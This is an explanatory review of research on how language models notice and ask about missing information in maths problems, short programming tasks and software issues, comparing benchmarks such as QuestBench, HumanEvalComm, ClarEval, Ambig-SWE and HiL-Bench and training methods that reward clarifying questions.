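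The MATH results also seem to omit six of the 58 problems, since every percentage in that column corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 52. Gemma's lead on MATH partly reflects a general tendency to abstain, as it also abstained on 11.5% of the full MATH problems.

In much of the extra text, models try to find an interpretation that yields an answer. When asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, the reasoning model s1.1 considered mathematical constants, particle physics and the positions of letters in the Greek alphabet. After dozens of paragraphs it settled on ancient Greek numerals, in which gamma is 3 and xi is 60, and answered 63.

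The models often expressed doubt early. A judging model found some suspicion of a missing condition in 95.5% of R1's responses to damaged GSM8K problems, but R1 abstained on only 16.5%. The suspicion appeared, on average, around the second paragraph. The published suspicion rates cover only the damaged problems, so a model that voices doubts about every problem would score just as high.

Huang, Qin and colleagues asked a stricter question, whether R1 recognised a need to ask for information, and found less awareness. On the missing-premise problems where R1 asked nothing, a judge found that it recognised this need in 21% to 24% of its chains of thought. In about three-quarters, it tried to fill the gap with assumptions or guesses. Together, the two results suggest that R1 usually noticed something odd but tried to resolve it by itself.

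Models asked for missing information much more often when told they could. Huang, Qin and colleagues gave five reasoning models the incomplete MATH problems, first alone and then with an instruction to ask for information if they needed it. When a premise was missing, the models asked in 21% to 34% of cases without the instruction and in 49% to 56% with it. Even with the instruction, no model asked about more than 2.5% of the full problems. With the instruction, R1's thinking on missing-premise problems was 0.61 times as long as on full problems when it asked, and 2.11 times as long when it didn't.

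Without the instruction, the five models asked in only 4% to 35% of the cases with a missing goal, even though a missing goal should be easier to notice because the text contains no question. When R1 and Qwen3 didn't ask, they invented a goal more than 90% of the time.

### Picking the one question that helps

A model that notices that information is missing still has to work out what to ask. QuestBench tests this with a stricter design, in which knowing the value of exactly one unknown would make the problem solvable. The model must choose from several questions the one that asks for that value.

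Suppose an alarm sounds exactly when the system is armed and the door is open, and a lamp is on exactly when somebody is in the hall. A solver is told that the system is armed and must work out whether the alarm is sounding. It doesn't know whether the door is open or whether anybody is in the hall, but only the door matters. The solver can find this out by working backwards from the alarm to the conditions it depends on. It can also take each unknown fact in turn, try every value, and check whether the answer is then settled. Either search can be long in a problem with dozens of linked rules.

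The design has to exclude problems with several equally good clarifying questions. The problem about Paige's homework would be a poor fit, because either the number of maths problems or the number of science problems she finished would be enough to solve it.

Li and colleagues built four sets of problems. GSM-Q contains primary-school word problems, and GSME-Q expresses similar problems as equations. Logic-Q leaves out whether one statement is true, as in the alarm example, and Planning-Q leaves out part of the starting position in a planning task. The models did very well on the two maths sets but were right only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning. Some failed to pick the right question even when they could solve the full version.

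A model's maths ability does not reliably predict whether it can identify what to ask. Li and colleagues found that better reasoning helped only up to a point, and that the link between solving a problem and choosing the right question varied by domain. The percentages are now dated because they come from models such as GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Huang, Qin and colleagues object that choosing from a list does not test whether a model would ask unprompted. The list does reveal that something is missing, which is a limitation if the aim is to predict everyday behaviour. But using a list lets researchers measure which question a model chooses separately from whether it would ask at all.

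Real requests may lack more than one fact. Zitnik Lab's *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* covers logic problems that need several answers. It finds that models usually do better when they spread the same number of questions over several turns than when they ask them all at once. One likely reason is that the first answer can show which of the remaining questions still matter.

### Training models to admit a gap

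A small amount of training can make models worse at handling problems with a missing condition. Fan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on just 50 of R1's responses to undefined formulas. Afterwards, it wrote longer answers to GSM8K problems, whether or not a condition had been removed, and abstained less often when one had.

Huang, Qin and colleagues instead trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of correct solutions to full problems and clarifying questions about incomplete ones. It responded with a clarifying question to 78% of the MATH problems with a missing premise. A second version, trained on R1's chains of thought as well as its final responses, did so for 57%, but it solved 81% of the full problems, compared with 73% for the first. The official Qwen3-8B reasoning model, built from the same base, responded with a question in 52% of the missing-premise cases and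 solved 98% of the full problems. Its makers trained it far more extensively, so learning to ask does not by itself explain the gap in solving ability.

In *reinforcement learning*, by contrast, the model produces its own responses, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Tong and colleagues compared three kinds of reward in 2026. The first went only to correct answers on full problems. The second also rewarded "I don't know" on unanswerable ones. The third followed their five-step scale, from −1 for making a hidden assumption to +1 for asking about the missing fact. About 30% of the training problems used with this third reward were damaged. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, including its scores on GSM8K and on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition.

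| Training | Missing-Premise Benchmark | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.81 | 83.69 | 37.08 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 8.66 | 93.85 | 64.58 |
| Reward for "I don't know" as well | 48.72 | 88.02 | 63.33 |
| Five-step reward | 51.73 | 91.50 | 64.16 |

Rewarding only correct answers improved the model's maths but made it much worse at handling missing premises. The model had already had some training on Tong and colleagues' data, so part of the decline may come from losing what it gained from that training. A Llama model without that training started at 3.28 and rose slightly to 6.18 under the same reward.

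The five-step reward clearly beats the answer-only reward, but its lead over "I don't know" training is only three points. Its score of 51.73 is also barely above the 50 that a model would get by always refusing. A model that asked half the time and invented a number the other half could also average near 50. Tong and colleagues' record of the training is more encouraging, because refusals appeared early and formulas and questions then gradually replaced some of them. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 57.20 with the five-step reward, against 49.43 with "I don't know" training.

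Even the model rewarded only for correct answers could often recognise a gap when it was allowed to say so. It scored just 8.84 on UMWP under the five-step scale. When the researchers added a sentence telling it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know, it scored 74.11% for doing so. Much of the damage from the answer-only reward was to the model's readiness to report a gap, and the added sentence restored a good deal of that readiness.

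Training on too many damaged problems also makes a model worse at solving intact ones. In a shorter experiment, Tong and colleagues raised the share of damaged problems from 10% to 50%. The score on the Missing-Premise Benchmark rose from 28.28 to 53.19, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.49% to 82.10%. They chose 30% as a compromise between the two.

Among larger models tested without any of this training, GPT-5 scored highest at 20.07, and the others scored between 4.11 and 12.32. A model that always guessed and openly stated its guess would score above 20 on the five-step scale. GPT-5 also served as the judge, but human experts agreed with about 98% of its labels on a sample of its own responses. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its score is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

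A breakdown of the results by type of deletion is hard to interpret. GPT-5 scores below 12 on all six types listed, and those scores can't average to 20.07. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the breakdown can't show which kinds of missing premise are hardest to notice.

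## How are short programming problems made incomplete?

Short programming problems contain several descriptions of the same behaviour, so a detail deleted from one often remains in another. In a maths problem, each condition usually appears only once, so an editor can remove it with one cut.

The usual source is HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems from OpenAI. Each problem asks for a single function. One of them is about swapping capital and small letters:

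| Part of the problem | In this problem | What a solver can learn from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Name | flip_case | the job is to reverse upper and lower case |
| Signature | one string in, one string out | the number and type of inputs, and the form of the result |
| Description | turn lowercase into uppercase and uppercase into lowercase | the whole task |
| Sample result | "Hello" becomes "hELLO" | nearly the whole task |
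| Hidden tests | more inputs with their required outputs | nothing, because the solver never sees them |

A programmer could write the right function from the name and the sample, even without the description. When Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 make this problem incomplete, it removed the name, the signature and the sample but kept the sentence about flipping lowercase and uppercase. GPT-4 cut the wrong parts, because a programmer now lacks only the name the tests will use to call the function.

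### Changing the examples along with the text

One HumanEvalComm problem asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. To make it incomplete, Wu and Fard removed the 1 from the description and also cut the samples, which would have revealed it. They kept the function's name, incr_list. The variant probably still breaks their rule that it must be impossible to write correct code without asking a question, because programmers who read "increment" with no number normally add 1.

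Another of Wu and Fard's variants is better. The original problem asks how many times one string occurs in another and says that overlapping cases count. A sample result also shows this, since the answer for "aa" in "aaaa" is three, and it would be two without overlaps. Wu and Fard removed both the sentence about overlaps and the samples. The function's name, how_many_times, fits either way of counting, so a solver has to ask or guess.

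Sometimes the function's name has to be removed as well as part of its description. HumanEval includes a function called pairs_sum_to_zero, which checks whether two numbers in a list add up to zero. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) prints an incomplete version in which the function is called "candidate" and the description breaks off after "two distinct elements in the list that". The original name would have made the rest of the sentence obvious.

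Wu and Fard also combined faults. One version of the list problem says only that the elements are "incremented by a number" and keeps the false samples from the contradictory version, in which [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 4, 5]. Both samples add 2, so they no longer conflict with the description. Together they fully specify a function that adds 2, while the tests still require adding 1. Wu and Fard nevertheless label this version both ambiguous and inconsistent. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the problems with this pair of faults, compared with 53% when only the samples were wrong.

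HumanEvalComm has 164 variants for each single fault but far fewer for some pairs of faults. Only 34 variants are both inconsistent and incomplete, because deleting a passage often removes the words or samples that the other edit would have changed.

Wu, Khaku and colleagues define an incomplete programming problem formally. Let $R$ be the written requirements, $h$ a program, and $h \vdash R$ the statement that the program satisfies them. Let $H$ be the set of all programs that satisfy $R$, and $H^*$ the set of programs the user would accept. The problem is incomplete if there is a missing requirement $r_{\text{missing}}$ such that

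$$H^* = \{h : h \vdash R \cup \{r_{\text{missing}}\}\} \subset H.$$

In an incomplete problem, some programs meet every written requirement but are still wrong, and one more requirement would rule them out. By this definition every incomplete problem is also ambiguous, which may be one reason the labels overlap so much in practice. A problem is inconsistent if $H$ is empty, meaning no program can satisfy everything in the text.

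Under this definition, a problem can be incomplete even if convention suggests the missing detail. The shortened list problem counts as incomplete because adding 2 to each number satisfies "elements incremented", even though most programmers would get it right. Wu and Fard's rule is stricter because it also excludes gaps that a sensible reader would fill correctly.

### Larger collections

Larbi and colleagues applied their edits to HumanEval and to MBPP, a set of 974 beginner-level Python problems. Five researchers reviewed every variant and judged that 85% were natural and 93% contained the intended fault. The team corrected the rest by hand until the reviewers accepted them all.

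Some of the accepted cuts do make the problem ambiguous. One problem asks how many distinct characters a string contains, regardless of case. Without the last phrase and the samples, the answer for "xyzXYZ" could be three or six. But another accepted variant asks for a function called strlen that will "Return length of string", which is still a complete instruction.

For Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, the source was a mixture of 150 HumanEval problems and 600 from LiveCodeBench, a newer collection that draws on programming contests. GPT-4o rewrote each of the 750 problems in three ways, which gave 2,250 variants:

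| Type of change | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | return the sum of all even numbers in a list | write a function to process a list of integers |
| Missing premise | find the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string | find a palindrome using the given string |
| Vague term | sort a list of dictionaries by their "id" key | organize the list of items based on the "id" |

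Three senior engineers reviewed the variants, and the team discarded or rewrote about 12%. The variant with a vague term shows how hard such a review is. Li and colleagues count a model as failing if it sorts the items in ascending order without asking about direction. But the original problem doesn't give a direction either, and ascending order is the normal default, so the model has probably done what the original asked for.

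Fang, Li and colleagues (July 2026) object in *ClarifyCodeBench* that HumanEvalComm does not record which gap each problem contains or what type it is. A researcher can work out the gap by comparing the original problem with the incomplete one, but without a record it is hard to score whether a model asked about the right thing, or to compare types of missing detail.

Their own collection has 419 LiveCodeBench problems. Two doctoral students made one to three deletions in each and added nothing. For every deletion, they wrote the question a model should ask and took the answer directly from the deleted text. They also sorted the gaps into ten types, such as undefined terms, boundary cases, and tie-breaking rules.

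### How far success falls

The table shows the share of problems that models solved on their first attempt. In the *ClarEval* row, "Missing" means a missing premise, and the "Original" figure comes from problems whose gaps the researchers had already filled.

| Collection | Model | Original | Missing | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalComm | GPT-3.5 | 65.6% | 28.0% | 33.8% | 53.3% |
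| HumanEvalComm | DeepSeek Coder 7B | 71.8% | 45.1% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Larbi and colleagues, HumanEval | GPT-4 | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Larbi and colleagues, HumanEval | Qwen2.5 32B | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| Larbi and colleagues, MBPP | GPT-4 | 38.6% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| *ClarEval* | GPT-4o | 89.0% | 10.4% | 6.7% | not tested |

Contradictions lower scores the least in HumanEvalComm and the most in Larbi and colleagues' variants, probably because the editors put them in different places. Wu and Fard usually changed only the samples, so a model that follows the description passes. Larbi and colleagues changed the instruction itself. For example, their contradictory strlen problem asks for the length "in string format", but the tests still expect a number, so a model that returns text as instructed fails. The 6.7% therefore partly measures how often GPT-4 ignored the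 new instruction.

The *ClarEval* scores are so low partly because its edits remove so much that nobody could know, for example, that "process them" means adding up the even numbers. With a missing goal, GPT-4o solved 9.8% of the problems. Li and colleagues conclude that vague terms are the hardest type, but that ranking may rest on a gap of only five or six problems, which is too small to support it. All four of their percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 164, the size of HumanEval. If that was the test set, GPT-4o solved 11 problems with vague terms, 16 with a missing goal and 17 with a missing premise.

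Some programs fail because of a mismatch with the tests rather than a misunderstanding of the task. Li and colleagues corrected for this by repairing function names before running the tests. Of the 3,114 errors that Larbi and colleagues recorded, 2,573 were type errors, which in Python often mean that a function received the wrong number or kind of inputs. For example, one MBPP problem asks for the *n* smallest items in a dataset, but the incomplete version asks only for "items from a dataset". A model given the incomplete version may write a function with one input, which will crash when a test supplies two. But about a fifth of the type errors came from the original problems, so the deletions can't explain them all.

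### How often models ask

In HumanEvalComm, the instructions let the model either write code or ask questions. Most responses contained code. GPT-3.5 asked questions on 32% of the incomplete problems but only 6% of the ambiguous ones and 6% of the inconsistent ones. For DeepSeek Coder, the rates were 49%, 26% and 15%. These rates are approximate because the researchers counted any response that was not purely code as a question, including code with an explanation.

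When Wu and Fard removed random blocks of text from problem descriptions, GPT-3.5 rarely responded with questions until the cut was very large. It did so in 2% of cases after a 30% cut, 5% after a 50% cut and 54% after a 90% cut. The share of tests passed was 50% after the 30% cut and 41% after the 50% cut, then rose to 45% after the 90% cut, probably because the model had received answers to its questions.

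Larbi and colleagues had each model label 300 original and 300 altered problems as clear or unclear, without letting it ask questions. They scored the labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best score was 0.47. *ClarEval* tells the agent to ask whenever something is unclear and not to guess, so its results can't show how often models would ask unprompted. Even with these instructions, the eleven agents identified only 54% to 66% of the missing technical requirements in their first reply.

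The models in *ClarifyCodeBench* are newer, though all had been overtaken by late 2026. They could ask one question at a time, for up to six rounds. Its problems contain 1.65 gaps on average:

| Model | Questions per problem | Solved, original | Solved, after asking or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 50.0% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 52.5% | 41.1% |
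| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.54 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 43.8% | 29.8% |

Gemini asked the most questions, but many had nothing to do with the deleted details. When a problem had two gaps, no model asked about both in more than 8% of cases. Three models asked about every gap in numerical precision, but none asked about more than one in eight of the gaps in comparison rules. The percentages for the rarer types of gap look like fractions with very small denominators, so those comparisons may rest on a handful of gaps.

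Models can be trained to ask more questions. Wu, Khaku and colleagues had Gemini create almost 30,000 defective problems with matching questions, and trained DeepSeek Coder on them. On a corrected version of HumanEvalComm, the trained model asked questions 64% of the time, up from 24%, but solved only 29% of the problems, down from 42%. It still solved about 75% of the original problems, so it had kept most of its programming ability. The loss was largest on the ambiguous problems, where its success rate halved. Many of those may have been solvable from the samples, which would make asking unnecessary but wouldn't explain why it lowered the success rate. Either the answers were poor or the trained model used them badly.

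The trained model's questions could also fail to address the missing detail. For the broken-off sentence about two distinct elements, its question was what the function should return if the list contains two distinct elements. The text already gives the return value, True, but not which condition the two elements have to meet.

### Can a model pass without asking?

Many of the incomplete problems in HumanEvalComm can be solved without asking for the missing details. CodeQwen1.5, a small programming model, asked questions about 1.3% of them and solved 47%.

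Wu and Fard found that their experiment was partly responsible. The language model that answered questions could see the original problem, and it sometimes supplied the missing detail to a model that hadn't asked a question. Graduate students who checked a sample of CodeQwen's responses found such leaks in 41% of those without a question. If leaks were equally common on incomplete problems, and CodeQwen solved the leaked problems at its usual rate of 77%, leaks would account for about 31 of the 47 percentage points. The other 16 would have to come from clues left in the problem, convention, luck or memory.

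Even the printed example of a successful conversation has this flaw. The problem was to count how many times one string occurs in another. DeepSeek Coder asked about empty strings and strings that do not occur, but not about overlaps. The answering model said, without being asked, that overlapping occurrences count. DeepSeek Coder then wrote a program that skips past each match, so it would find "aa" in "aaaa" two times instead of three. Wu and Fard report that this program passed all the tests, which is hard to reconcile with the printed code.

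Wu, Khaku and colleagues suggest that CodeQwen had seen HumanEval in training, because in their corrected collection it never asked a question and still solved 47% of the incomplete problems. That is plausible for such a well-known benchmark, but the evidence is weak. CodeQwen's scores for all three single faults match those from the first version to two decimal places, although the researchers had rewritten some of the problems in between. They may have carried over the old results, which included problems with leaks.

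Leaks and questions can't explain every pass, however. On the ambiguous problems, GPT-3.5 asked a question in only 6% of cases, and the students found leaks in fewer than 1% of its responses that didn't ask a question. It solved 34% of these problems, so it must have solved at least a quarter of them without help. Larbi and colleagues' models couldn't ask questions or receive leaked details, yet GPT-4 solved 45% of the incomplete HumanEval problems and Qwen2.5 solved 61%.

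A model can pass once by guessing, even if no clue to the deleted detail remains. There are only two obvious ways to count overlapping strings, so a model that picks one blindly will often be right. Running several models several times on each variant, without letting them ask questions, would show which variants are reliably solvable and which were passed by luck.

A failure also doesn't prove that the information was missing. Fang and colleagues show three failures that they attribute to deletions, but in two of them the remaining text is enough to work out what the program should do. One problem starts with a stack of 100 cards and allows at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes one card. The deleted sentence says that the stack always has a card to remove. This follows from the two numbers, but the model's program started with an empty stack and crashed. In the other, the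 students removed a sample in which "ABC" becomes "ABCBA". The text still asks for a shortest palindrome that starts with the given string, but the model's program would return "ABCCBA", which is one letter too long.

In both cases the model had solved the full version, so the deleted text had helped it even though it added no requirement. A model can therefore score lower on a shortened problem because a reminder or a worked example is missing, as well as because a fact is missing.

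## What happens when software issues are stripped of detail?

A software issue describes a fault or a missing feature in a large code base. It may name the method that fails, include the error message, and explain what should happen instead. Without these details, an agent has to find the fault itself before it can repair it.

The usual source for these experiments is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Human reviewers filtered the larger SWE-bench collection to remove issues whose text was too vague or whose tests were faulty. For each issue, the agent gets the text and a copy of the project from the time of the report. Its *resolve rate* is the share of issues for which its changes pass the tests.

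### Three settings for each issue

For *Ambig-SWE*, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had GPT-4o shorten all 500 issues. One shortened issue reveals only that "a method" fails on byte input (raw data rather than text), although a similar method can handle it. The missing name is Header.fromstring. Agents worked in three settings:

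| Setting | What the agent reads | Can it ask questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | the original issue and the developers' discussion of it | no |
| Hidden | the shortened issue | no |
| Interaction | the shortened issue and a notice that the user has more details | yes, in up to three messages |

The settings differ in more than the deleted details. In the Full setting, the agent also sees the developers' discussion, which the team added to widen the gap in knowledge. In the Interaction setting, the team tells the agent that information is missing and asks it to begin with questions, so the agent doesn't have to notice the omission itself. The team made questions compulsory because the models otherwise started work on most issues without asking any. Even then, Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions, so the team gave it a separate opening phase in which it could write only questions.

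GPT-4o simulated the user and had slightly more information than the original issue contained. All agents ran in OpenHands, software that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder were limited to 100 steps and the four older models to 30, so comparisons within a model are safer than comparisons between models.

### How much asking helped

All six models solved significantly more issues in the Interaction setting than in the Hidden one, and more again in the Full setting.

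| Model | Interaction | Interaction as a share of Full | Full rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% | 69% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | not stated | not known |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | up to 80% | at least 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | up to 80% | at least 35% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 59% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% | 9% |

The Interaction rates here are weighted averages of the rates for runs where the agent obtained the locations of the files to change and runs where it didn't. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also give 41.8% for Sonnet 4 when discussing its questions, but this can't be right for the same runs, because Sonnet 4 solved over 60% of the issues in both groups.

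The implied Full rates look plausible. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists 70.4% for Sonnet 4 and 53.0% for Sonnet 3.5 in OpenHands on the standard benchmark. The close match for Sonnet 4 suggests that the model gained little from the developers' discussion.

In the Hidden setting, the same breakdown gives only rough limits for two models. DeepSeek-V2 solved between 4.6% and 7.3% of the shortened issues without asking, and Llama solved fewer than 4.3%. Sonnet 4 attempted only 100 of the 500 issues in this setting because it explored the code so extensively that the runs became expensive.

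Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that asking improved performance by "up to 74%" over the Hidden setting. This is a percentage of the Hidden resolve rate, so an agent that solved 20% of the issues without asking would solve about 35% by asking. The figure can't be in percentage points, because no model solved more than about 62% of the issues in the Interaction setting.

To measure how much the answers added, the team converted each shortened issue into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They made a second embedding after the agent had received its answers. If $Q$ is the first list and $P$ the second, the distance between them is

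$$1 - \frac{P \cdot Q}{\lVert P \rVert \, \lVert Q \rVert}.$$

A distance of 0 means that the two lists point in the same direction, so the answers added almost nothing. Llama's average was 0.101, the lowest of the six. In one conversation, Llama asked about workarounds, but the simulated user had no information about any. The two Sonnet models asked which method failed on byte input, and the user named it.

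Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku obtained almost the same amount of information by this measure, 0.136 and 0.135, but Sonnet solved 40% of the issues and Haiku 28%. Sonnet is better at programming, and the two models performed similarly relative to their own results in the Full setting. The measure is crude because it gives no extra weight to the one fact that a repair depends on.

More questions didn't reliably produce more solutions. Qwen asked 6.0 questions per issue and Sonnet 4 asked 4.0, but their information gains were similar (0.179 and 0.171). Sonnet 4 tended to explore the code first and ask only about what it couldn't find there. Being able to ask didn't reduce the number of steps either. Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't, while Qwen averaged about 65 in both cases.

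### Do agents notice that details are missing?

Requiring an agent to ask questions can't show whether it would recognise an incomplete issue. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave the models a mixture of full and shortened issues and let them choose whether to ask. They counted only questions asked in the first three turns.

The agent was given one of three instructions, which differed in how strongly they encouraged it to ask questions. The neutral instruction was to ask if anything was unclear. The moderate one was to check carefully for missing details before attempting a solution. In the strong one, the agent was told that success depended on having all the relevant details. In the table, the first percentage is how often the model asked about shortened issues, and the second is how often it asked about full ones.

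| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Qwen never asked clarifying questions, which was correct only for the full issues, so its accuracy was 50%. Llama did no better when encouraged to ask, because it asked about nearly every issue. DeepSeek asked less often as the encouragement grew stronger, which is hard to explain.

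Sonnet 4 had the best accuracy, 89% with strong encouragement. But an agent could tell most full issues from the summaries by length alone, because full issues often contain code and error messages, while the summaries are short and abstract. Sonnet 4's success therefore doesn't show that it would notice one missing sentence in an otherwise detailed issue. Most of the other models did badly, which is striking when the difference in length was so easy to detect.

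### Giving a second agent the job of asking

An agent repairing software has to read code, make edits and judge whether it has enough information. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, divide this work between two agents. One navigates the project and edits the code, while the other monitors the record of that work for signs that information is missing. They tested this arrangement on shortened SWE-bench Verified issues.

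The table gives the resolve rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as reported in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the study. The other two columns are calculated from those rates.

| Arrangement | Resolve rate | Share of the full-issue rate | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened issue, no questions | 54.8% | 78% | 0% |
| Shortened issue, one agent that can ask | 61.2% | 87% | 41% |
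| Shortened issue, separate agent for detecting gaps | 69.4% | 99% | 94% |
| Full issue | 70.4% | 100% | 100% |

The last column uses the formula

$$\frac{R_{\text{ask}} - R_{\text{hidden}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{hidden}}},$$

where each $R$ is a resolve rate. For the single agent this is (61.2 − 54.8) / (70.4 − 54.8), or 41%.

The two calculated columns differ sharply for the single agent. When it could ask questions, it reached 87% of the full-issue rate, close to the 89% that Vijayvargiya and colleagues report for Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4.5 reached 78% without asking anything, so its questions recovered less than half of the drop caused by the deletions. The 89% for Sonnet 4 also includes the issues it could have solved without asking.

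Assigning detection and coding to separate agents helped much more. The two-agent system solved 41 more issues than the single agent and only five fewer than an agent with the full text. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also improved, solving 69.4% of the stripped issues with two agents and 61.6% with one. It solved 72.8% when given the full text.

The Sonnet system also chose well which issues to ask about. It asked no questions about 156 of the 500 issues and solved 120 of them, while the agent that couldn't ask solved 121. Its entire gain came from the other 344 issues, where it did ask questions and solved 227, compared with 153 for the agent that couldn't ask.

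Kimi asked questions on 87% of issues, compared with Sonnet's 69%, and averaged 8.7 questions to Sonnet's 3.1, but both got the same overall score. The timing of the questions may have mattered more than their number. The single Sonnet agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, when it might already have built on a wrong assumption, while the two-agent system asked 85% of its questions in the early and middle stages.

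This advantage may not carry over to other kinds of task. *CONTRA* (2026) applied the *Ask or Assume?* method to the short programming problems in ClarifyCodeBench, using newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the method often missed necessary questions. Part of the reason may be that a short problem gives a monitoring agent less work to observe. CONTRA's own method, which collects many possible questions and then filters them, balanced coverage and relevance better with all four models in the study.

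### Hiding several facts and scoring the questions

Models may remember SWE-bench Verified issues and their solutions from training, which would help them fill in missing details without asking. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), therefore takes its software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. It also includes tasks in which an agent turns an ordinary question into a database query.

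For HiL-Bench, human annotators planted three to five separate gaps, called *blockers*, in each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks, rather than summarizing the whole task. In one software task, the agent isn't told what value a parser (a program that interprets structured text) should return when it fails. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without knowing how short a quick stop must be. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions, so HiL-Bench only partly measures the effect of deleting details.

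Many of the gaps become apparent only during the work. When Elfeki and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions about the database tasks, it identified 11% of the blockers without access to the databases and 61% with access. In *Ambig-SWE*, by contrast, an agent can often tell from the first line that the request is vague.

HiL-Bench scores the questions as well as the finished work. *Precision* is the share of an agent's questions that address a blocker, and *recall* is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. The combined score is

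$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

An agent that asks about everything gets a low Ask-F1 score. If it asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five blockers, and only four of them are relevant, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%.

The results for the software tasks are below. "Full information" means the agent received every missing answer at the start, and both columns of solved tasks use pass@3.

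| Model | Solved, full information | Solved, able to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The commentary gives slightly different figures, including 12% for the best model that could ask. Either way, the fall is far larger than in *Ask or Assume?*, partly because Elfeki and colleagues kept a task only if models passed it in at most 5% of attempts without asking. They also designed the blockers so that an agent has to resolve all of them to succeed. HiL-Bench is a demanding test of asking, but its scores aren't estimates of how often missing details cause failure in ordinary software work.

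Having several blockers also makes success rare, even for an agent that finds a fair number of them. Gemini resolved 36% of the blockers. If it had a 36% chance of resolving each one independently, it would resolve all four in a typical task about 1.7% of the time (0.36⁴). Over three runs, it would have about a 5% chance of doing so at least once, close to the 5.3% of tasks it actually solved.

A model with a lower Ask-F1 can still solve more tasks. On software, Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but solved the most tasks. Many of its questions were irrelevant, which lowered its score but didn't stop it from completing the work. On the database tasks, it had the highest Ask-F1 (57.5%) and solved the most tasks (39.3%).

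Training can improve this behaviour. Elfeki and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward based on Ask-F1 to train Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on one of the two kinds of task also helped with the other.

Newer models ask somewhat more often, but many of their questions are not about the missing information. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) tests agents that operate ordinary computer programs for simulated users. On information tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. Across all models, only 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. These tasks are too different from software repair for a direct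 comparison with HiL-Bench.

### When many details disappear together

GPT-4o's summaries in *Ambig-SWE* remove different amounts of useful information. The summary of the byte-input issue omits the name of the failing method. Another summary names the faulty code, InheritDocstrings, and explains that it misses properties because it checks only for functions, which gives an agent much of the diagnosis. The average resolve rate on shortened issues combines cases like these, so it doesn't correspond to any particular amount of missing information.

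Even for a single issue, comparing results on the full and shortened versions can't show which omission caused a failure. Suppose an issue contains both the name of a failing method and an error message that points to it. Either would lead the agent to the fault, so deleting one might do no harm, while deleting both could make the agent fail. If the agent fails with a summary that omits both, the result shows that the loss matters, but not that either detail would have been enough.

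The lists of deleted details that Vijayvargiya and colleagues reconstructed don't show how much each detail mattered, and neither do the agents' questions. An agent often receives several answers before it starts work, and it chooses which facts to request, so the facts it obtains depend partly on its ability.

*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) cuts detail just as drastically, but more uniformly. To write the opening request, a language model paraphrases the issue's title, then removes any critical details that might let the agent avoid a conversation. Human reviewers had to change only 13% of these requests. The agent starts with little more than the general problem, so its score can't show whether the error message or the expected behaviour would have helped it more.

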